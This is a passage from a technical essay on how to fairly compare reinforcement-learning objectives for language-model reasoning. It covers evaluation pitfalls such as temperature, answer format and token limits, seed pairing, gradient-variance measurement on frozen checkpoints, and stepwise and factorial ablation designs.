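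| One training problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The first two rows come from Shao and colleagues. The reported scores in the third row come from Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique. With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards falls from nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards to less than half.

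The last column mixes two test set-ups, so it is only a rough correction. A reader of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, the LessWrong version of the critique, pointed out that a better set-up might raise the trained model's score by just as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally retest every model in one set-up, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers provided insufficient evidence, which seems fair and is a weaker claim than saying they were wrong.

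The team behind the random-reward experiments did not directly rebut the critique, but it later published a study of prompts. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, with no training. The team maintains that its training results hold across several prompts, but the finding supports the critics' main point because it shows that changing the prompt can produce a gain as large as some of those from training.

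VeriFree was also among the seven papers. According to the same summary, it was criticized for testing at temperature 0, which Qwen3's documentation advises against. That could understate the scores of the Qwen models in VeriFree's table. It matters less for the gap between VeriFree and the verifier arm, because subtracting one trained arm's score from the other's cancels a low starting score. The gap changes only if the setting affects the two arms differently.

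### When a shared setting favours one arm

Temperature can have this kind of uneven effect. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, the result reversed between greedy and sampled answers. Verma describes a 14B model that beat its base model by 16.7 points under greedy decoding but lost to it by 23.6 points with thinking mode on.

Lowering the temperature is not a good way to make results steadier. In Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance. Hochlehnert and colleagues would choose the best temperature for each model, which is reasonable if researchers choose it on separate questions and give every arm the same number of tries.

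Answer format can matter even more on multiple-choice tests. Scoring programs usually search the response for the final answer, and some look only inside a box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) took responses from several models before and after reinforcement learning and rescored them with a program that also reads answers in ordinary text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, one model's gain fell from 30.6 points to 9.8. Across four pairs of 7B models and three tests, including MMLU-Pro, 82% of the gain disappeared, because the trained models had mostly learned to put their answers in the box.

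Language models that read the responses independently gave a figure of 77%, so the result doesn't depend much on Lyu's program. But in a pair of 32B models trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

The same problem can arise between two trained arms. Suppose both are right 67% of the time, but the program finds an answer in 98% of one arm's responses and 95% of the other's. Format alone then gives the first arm a 2.0-point lead, which is larger than VeriFree's lead on MMLU-Pro. Zhou and colleagues' verifier arm lost reward when it left out the box, so its answers may have been easier to find, and VeriFree's true lead could be slightly larger than the table suggests.

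A shared token limit penalises the arm with longer responses. On GPQA-Diamond, VeriFree's lead at 8B disappeared when the limit rose, so the limit evidently did not hold VeriFree back. Only the share of cut-off responses in each arm would show this directly.

The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with two possible answers, 12 and 15, the log-probability arm scores 52% on single sampled attempts and the probability arm scores 60%. With two attempts, the log-probability arm finds the right answer in 76% of problems, while the probability arm repeats its first answer and stays at 60%. Which score matters depends on whether users will see one answer or can check several.

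### Rules for a comparison

These rules suit a comparison between two objectives:

- Train the two leading arms with at least four seeds each, and preferably five, using the same list of seeds for both. Tu and colleagues set the minimum at three with 95% intervals, which can be enough for a large gap.
- Calculate the gap question by question within each pair of runs. To cover all three sources of variation, a bootstrap should redraw both the seeds and the questions, keeping all answers to a question together.
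- Answer every question on a small benchmark at least ten times, and don't base a conclusion about the objective on 30 or 40 questions alone.
- Score every arm with greedy decoding and at a normal sampling temperature. If the paper claims a benefit from repeated attempts, report one attempt as well.
- Publish the share of responses with no readable answer and the share that reached the token limit, for each arm. Keeping the responses lets others rescore them without retraining anything.
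- Choose the main benchmark before training and report all the others. VeriFree's main table holds 27 comparisons between the two arms, and at the 5% level two equally good arms would produce one or two "significant" gaps. Mao and colleagues handle this with the Holm correction, under which the clearest of 27 gaps would need a p-value below 0.0019.

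## Experiments that isolate the estimator more directly

A final benchmark score is only indirect evidence about a gradient estimator. Many things besides gradient noise can affect the thousands of updates that produce it, and a less noisy estimator may not raise the score if noise was not limiting the model's performance.

Researchers can test an explanation such as VeriFree's lower variance more directly. They can compare gradients on a frozen model, give both arms the same random numbers, change one part of the method at a time, or vary the objective together with a setting that might interfere with it.

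### Both estimators on one frozen checkpoint

Measuring both estimators on one saved model rules out the differences that build up between the arms during training. For VeriFree and exact-match RLOO, the procedure is:

1. Save checkpoints from the start, middle and end of a run.
2. Sample a large pool of traces and answers from one checkpoint without updating it.
3. Divide the pool into $K$ minibatches of the size used in training. On each one, compute both arms' gradients from the same traces, before clipping and before Adam.
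4. Calculate each arm's variance across the $K$ gradients.
5. Divide it by the squared length of that arm's mean gradient.
6. Compare the two arms' mean gradients, which should agree if the objectives are the same.
7. Repeat with the other checkpoints.

For step 4, the variance of a minibatch gradient, summed over all the model's parameters, is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{K-1}\Big(\sum_{k}\|g_k\|^2-\frac1K\Big\|\sum_k g_k\Big\|^2\Big).$$

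The program needs only running totals of the gradients and of their squared lengths, so it doesn't have to store $K$ vectors with billions of entries.

Step 5 is necessary because an arm with smaller advantages has a smaller variance even if it is no more accurate. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance for a single prompt under simplifying assumptions. With groups of $n$, the variance for Dr. GRPO is $((n-1)/n)^2$ times the variance for RLOO. For groups of eight, Dr. GRPO's variance would be 23% lower only because its advantages are 7/8 as large. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses a normalised variance to compare MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO, whose updates differ in scale as well as direction.

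Step 6 has a trap. Two noisy averages always differ a little, so the squared distance between them is above zero even when the true means are equal. Splitting the minibatches into two halves avoids this. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the differences between the arms' mean gradients in each half, and the halves are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D_1\cdot D_2]=\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2,$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the true means. The product is zero on average when the arms agree. The same trick gives an uninflated squared length for step 5.

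The choice of prompts adds noise of its own. With $B$ rollouts, $m$ for each prompt, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, split the covariance of the gradient into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac1B\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\frac mB\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

$\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the noise from sampling different outputs for one prompt, and $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ comes from differences between prompts' average gradients. Changing the baseline, or replacing exact-match RLOO with VeriFree, affects only $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$. The same estimator can therefore give a large percentage reduction in total variance on similar prompts and a small one on varied prompts. Both arms of a comparison need the same prompts and group size, and a paper should report both.

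If the mean gradients differ, the variance alone can favour the wrong arm. Wei and colleagues define an estimator's alignment $c$ as the cosine between its mean gradient and the true gradient, and its noise scale $\nu$ as its normalised variance, scaled to a single rollout. With a batch of $B$ rollouts, the cosine between the sampled gradient and the true one is on average about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

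Suppose one estimator is biased but less noisy, with $c=0.8$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, and another is unbiased but noisier, with $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$. With batches of 100 rollouts, the biased estimator points closer to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.24 against 0.16. The unbiased estimator is closer once batches exceed about 4,300 rollouts, and at 10,000 its cosine similarity is 0.85 against 0.76.

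### Whether less noise goes with better scores

Lower variance often goes with higher scores, but ranking several arms by variance does not reliably rank them by score.

The cleanest evidence comes from *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). RLOO's baseline for a rollout is the average reward of the same prompt's other rollouts, which is noisy when there are few of them. The paper's shrinkage baseline moves this average part of the way towards the mean reward of the other prompts in the batch. It never uses the rollout's own reward, so the expected gradient stays the same and only the noise changes.

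They sampled 256 responses to each of 128 questions from Qwen3-4B-Base and used all of them to compute a reference gradient. They then drew 20 small batches of 64 questions from the same pool and measured the squared distance between each batch's gradient and the reference. The shrinkage baseline reduced this distance by 5.7 to 12.5% relative to RLOO. Each batch contained half of the questions behind the reference, so the choice of questions added less noise than it would in training. The baseline cannot reduce that noise, so the percentage reductions would probably be somewhat smaller in training.

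A separate experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with five seeds for each baseline. The table lists the resulting scores beside the reductions measured on the larger model.

| Rollouts per question | Reduction in squared distance | GSM8K, RLOO | GSM8K, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| 8 | 5.7% | 58.3 | 58.9 |

The average gain is 0.8 points, about three times its standard error, so the less noisy baseline seems to help. The gain is not largest where the noise fell most, but the three gains are too close to rank.

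Zeng and colleagues also tracked the variance during training, and it was 11 to 67% lower in the shrinkage arm in four experiments. These figures mix the effect of the baseline with the effect of learning. A model that has become more certain of its answers produces less noisy gradients with either baseline, so an arm that learns faster can have lower variance for that reason alone.

Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, compared five estimators with identical rewards, but on a recommender system rather than a reasoning model. The system suggests a sequence of films meant to gradually interest a user in a target film. The table gives the variance of the advantages, relative to plain REINFORCE in the first epoch, and two measures of success: the increase in the user's predicted interest in the target, and the number of places it rises in their predicted ranking.

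| Estimator | Variance, epoch 1 | Variance, epoch 3 | Gain in interest | Gain in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 330 |
| GRPO | 0.22 | 0.19 | 1.48 | 285 |
| A2C (with a critic) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.70 | 528 |
| Reward-to-go | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2.38 | 676 |
| ProRL | 0.06 | 0.05 | 2.85 | 728 |

ProRL has the lowest variance and the best results. But GRPO does worse than REINFORCE on both measures with about a fifth of the variance, and A2C starts with less variance than reward-to-go but ends with much worse results. Hou and colleagues link low variance to stable sequence lengths, yet GRPO's sequences stayed at the maximum of ten items throughout training. They measured the variance of advantages instead of gradients, and measured it on each method's own training run, so these numbers are weaker evidence than a frozen-checkpoint test.

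Choi, Ahn and colleagues proposed POISE, which predicts the baseline from the model's internal activations. They estimated gradient variance from the running averages that Adam already keeps, by subtracting the square of the average gradient from the average squared gradient. This takes almost no extra computation, but the estimate averages over many training steps, so it can't give the variance at a single checkpoint. On Qwen3-4B, POISE had lower variance than RLOO with the same two rollouts per prompt, and averaged 58.1 across the benchmarks to RLOO's 56.4. RLOO also had lower variance than DAPO, even after Choi and colleagues corrected for DAPO's larger advantages, but DAPO scored slightly higher, at 56.8. DAPO also differs from RLOO in its objective and group size, so only the comparison between POISE and RLOO provides much evidence about the baseline.

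### The same random numbers for both arms

Giving both arms the same seed can make the difference between them easier to measure. If each arm's score has standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds and the two scores have correlation $\rho$ when the seeds match, the variance of the gap is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

With $\rho=0.9$, a comparison needs a tenth as many runs as it would with independent seeds. With $\rho=0$, sharing seeds achieves nothing.

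*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that drops rollouts whose gradients point against the rest of the batch. Its GRPO experiments on GSM8K used five seeds, and runs with the same seed shared the data order and the randomness in the rollouts and any filtering. On the harder AIME task, each method had only one run because a run took more than 140 hours. The hardware for that task also assigned work unpredictably at startup, so a shared seed would not have guaranteed the same rollouts.

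The reported paired tests use a different kind of training, Direct Preference Optimization, in which the model learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. With 40% of the response pairs corrupted, the new method beat a reward-based filter by 3.4 points ($p=0.018$). With matched seeds, the standard deviation of the gap, inferred from the $p$-value, was about a quarter smaller than independent runs would have given. With 20% corrupted, it was more than a third larger. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so both results are compatible with a small benefit from matching seeds or none.

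Zeng and colleagues' GSM8K scores suggest no benefit from matching runs by seed either. If their table lists the seeds in the same order for each baseline, the gaps between matched runs with two rollouts have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with 0.8 for independent runs. The near-identical gaps across seeds in *The Illusion of Diversity* may therefore be unusual.

Using the same random numbers in both arms helps less as their rollouts diverge. After one update, the two models' token probabilities differ slightly, so the same random number occasionally selects a different token. If this happens for one token in a thousand, 63% of 1,000-token rollouts will diverge, and every later token in those rollouts may differ. The data order can stay the same for the whole run, unless a filter such as dynamic sampling changes it.

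Sharing seeds requires no extra compute, so it is worth doing, but researchers should calculate the gap for each seed instead of assuming that the pairing helped. They can also train both arms for only 20 steps from the same checkpoint, which keeps the models close. Repeating this from several checkpoints shows whether one arm reliably improves faster, though such short runs are weak evidence of where a full run would end.

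### From the verifier arm to VeriFree, one change at a time

Zhou and colleagues' main comparison changed several things at once. Training intermediate arms, which make only some of those changes, would show which ones mattered. All five arms below use a leave-one-out baseline, which removes the constant factor by which Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ.

| Arm | Training signal | What the change from the previous arm isolates |
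|---|---|---|
| A | Learned verifier, with format and length penalties | – |
| B | Learned verifier, no penalties | Rewarding format and length |
| C | Exact match with the reference answer | The verifier's mistakes, and its acceptance of equivalent answers |
| D | As C, but the reasoning term uses the probability of the reference answer | Answer noise in the credit each trace gets |
| E | As D, but the answer term uses the reference answer, weighted by its probability | Answer noise in how the model learns to answer |

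Arm E is VeriFree. The first two changes alter the objective. Arms C, D and E have the same expected gradient, so any systematic gap between them comes from noise in the gradient estimates. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' binary and probability arms correspond roughly to C and E.

Arm D is easy to build wrongly. Write $A_i^{r}$ for the leave-one-out advantage calculated from 0/1 rewards and $A_i^{q}$ for the one calculated from probabilities. The correct update for a rollout is

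$$A_i^{q}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid x)+A_i^{r}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i).$$

Using $A_i^{q}$ in both terms would reduce the answer term to noise. $A_i^{q}$ does not depend on which answer the model sampled, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i)$ averages to zero over sampled answers, so the model would get no signal about which answers are right.

The variance proof applies to the full change from C to E, but it does not guarantee that D is less noisy than C. The noise in C's two terms can partly cancel, and D removes the noise from only one of them. Measuring the variance of all three arms at a frozen checkpoint would settle this before any training runs.

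Arm C can also be used to vary the noise gradually. After each trace, the model samples $M$ answers instead of one, and the program averages the $M$ updates. The expected gradient is the same for every $M$, but the variance from sampling answers falls by a factor of $M$. As $M$ grows, the update approaches VeriFree's. Zhou and colleagues' answers are shorter than seven tokens, so sampling 16 per trace would take little extra compute. If learning speeds up steadily as $M$ goes from 1 to 4 to 16, noise was slowing it down. If all three runs look like VeriFree, the cause of VeriFree's lead over the learned verifier is a difference between arms A and C.

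The order of the changes can alter how much credit each one gets. An exact-match rule already rejects most answers that are too long, so the length penalty may matter less once the rule is in place. Suppose the scores are:

| | With penalties | Without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier | 60 | 57 |
| Exact match | 58 | 58 |

Removing the penalties first lowers the score by 3 points, and then switching to exact match raises it by 1. In the other order, the switch lowers the score by 2 points and removing the penalties has no effect. The total change is the same, but the penalties appear to matter only if they are removed first. Training all four combinations shows this interaction and takes only one more run than testing either order alone.

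Splitting a gap into steps also makes each part harder to detect. The number of runs needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so if four steps contribute equally, detecting one of them takes 16 times as many runs per arm as detecting the total. A team with a small budget should train A, C and E first and add B or D only where it finds a clear gap.

### Varying the objective and one suspect setting together

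A factorial design trains every combination of the chosen options. To find out whether a learning rate favours one objective, researchers train both objectives at each rate and compare the gaps. For two rates $h_1$ and $h_2$, the interaction is

$$\big[S(a,h_1)-S(b,h_1)\big]-\big[S(a,h_2)-S(b,h_2)\big].$$

If it is near zero, the choice between the two rates does not affect the comparison.

Wei and colleagues used this approach to compare PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, varying the task, its length, the batch size and how heavily PPO relied on its critic. In HalfCheetah episodes of 5 actions, GRPO outperformed every version of PPO at all batch sizes from 16 upwards. In episodes of 200 actions, the two versions of PPO that relied less on the critic still outperformed GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. On mathematics, GRPO overtook the version that relied most on its critic at a batch size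 of about 1,000, but only matched the other two. An experiment with only one batch size and one version of PPO could have supported either algorithm.

Papers more often use a leave-one-out ablation, which starts from the complete method and removes one part at a time. (This is unrelated to RLOO's leave-one-out baseline.) For four parts, it needs 5 configurations, while a full factorial needs 16. However, it can miss the importance of two parts that do the same job. If a method scores 60, and 59.5 when either part is removed alone, both look unnecessary, but the score could still fall to 50 when both are removed.

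Khatri and colleagues undid ScaleRL's choices one at a time, so they may have missed a similar interaction. The benefit of 32-bit arithmetic depends on the loss, so undoing both choices together could have had a larger effect. Hou and colleagues removed each of ProRL's two parts in turn. On the film data, the gain in interest fell from 2.85 to 2.56 without the position-specific baseline and to 1.24 without the reward centring. They did not test ProRL without both parts, so their ablation cannot show whether the parts' effects overlap.

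A factorial design with two objectives, three learning rates, two datasets and three seeds takes $2\times3\times2\times3=36$ runs. All 36 contribute to the estimate of the average gap between the objectives, which has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/18}=\sigma/3$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds. The interaction between objective and dataset has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{4/9}$, twice as large. A design that can just detect a difference between objectives will therefore usually miss an interaction of the same size.

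A team with a small budget should first cut the repeats at clearly poor learning rates, since one seed is enough to show that a run collapsed. Running one seed for each objective at each learning rate on the first dataset takes 6 runs. Running three new seeds for each objective at its best rate on both datasets takes 12 more, which reduces the total from 36 to 18. This design estimates the interaction between learning rate and objective less precisely, but it keeps the repeats that the main comparison needs. Dropping the second dataset removes another 6 runs. A team that suspects the data, as with JEPO's vanishing traces, should keep both datasets and drop a learning rate instead.

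### What a paper should report

Readers can work out what an experiment isolated if the paper gives:

- **Both updates in full**, with every penalty, coefficient and normalisation, and a statement of whether their averages are equal.
- **Every other difference between the arms**, such as the verifier, the filter or an extra tuning run.
- **Gradient measurements on shared checkpoints**: the normalised variance and the agreement between the means, with the batch size, group size and set of prompts.
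- **What the seeds controlled**, and the gap between the arms for each seed.
- **Every intermediate arm**, in the order the researchers made the changes.
- **Every cell of a factorial design**, including runs that collapsed, and which settings stayed fixed throughout.
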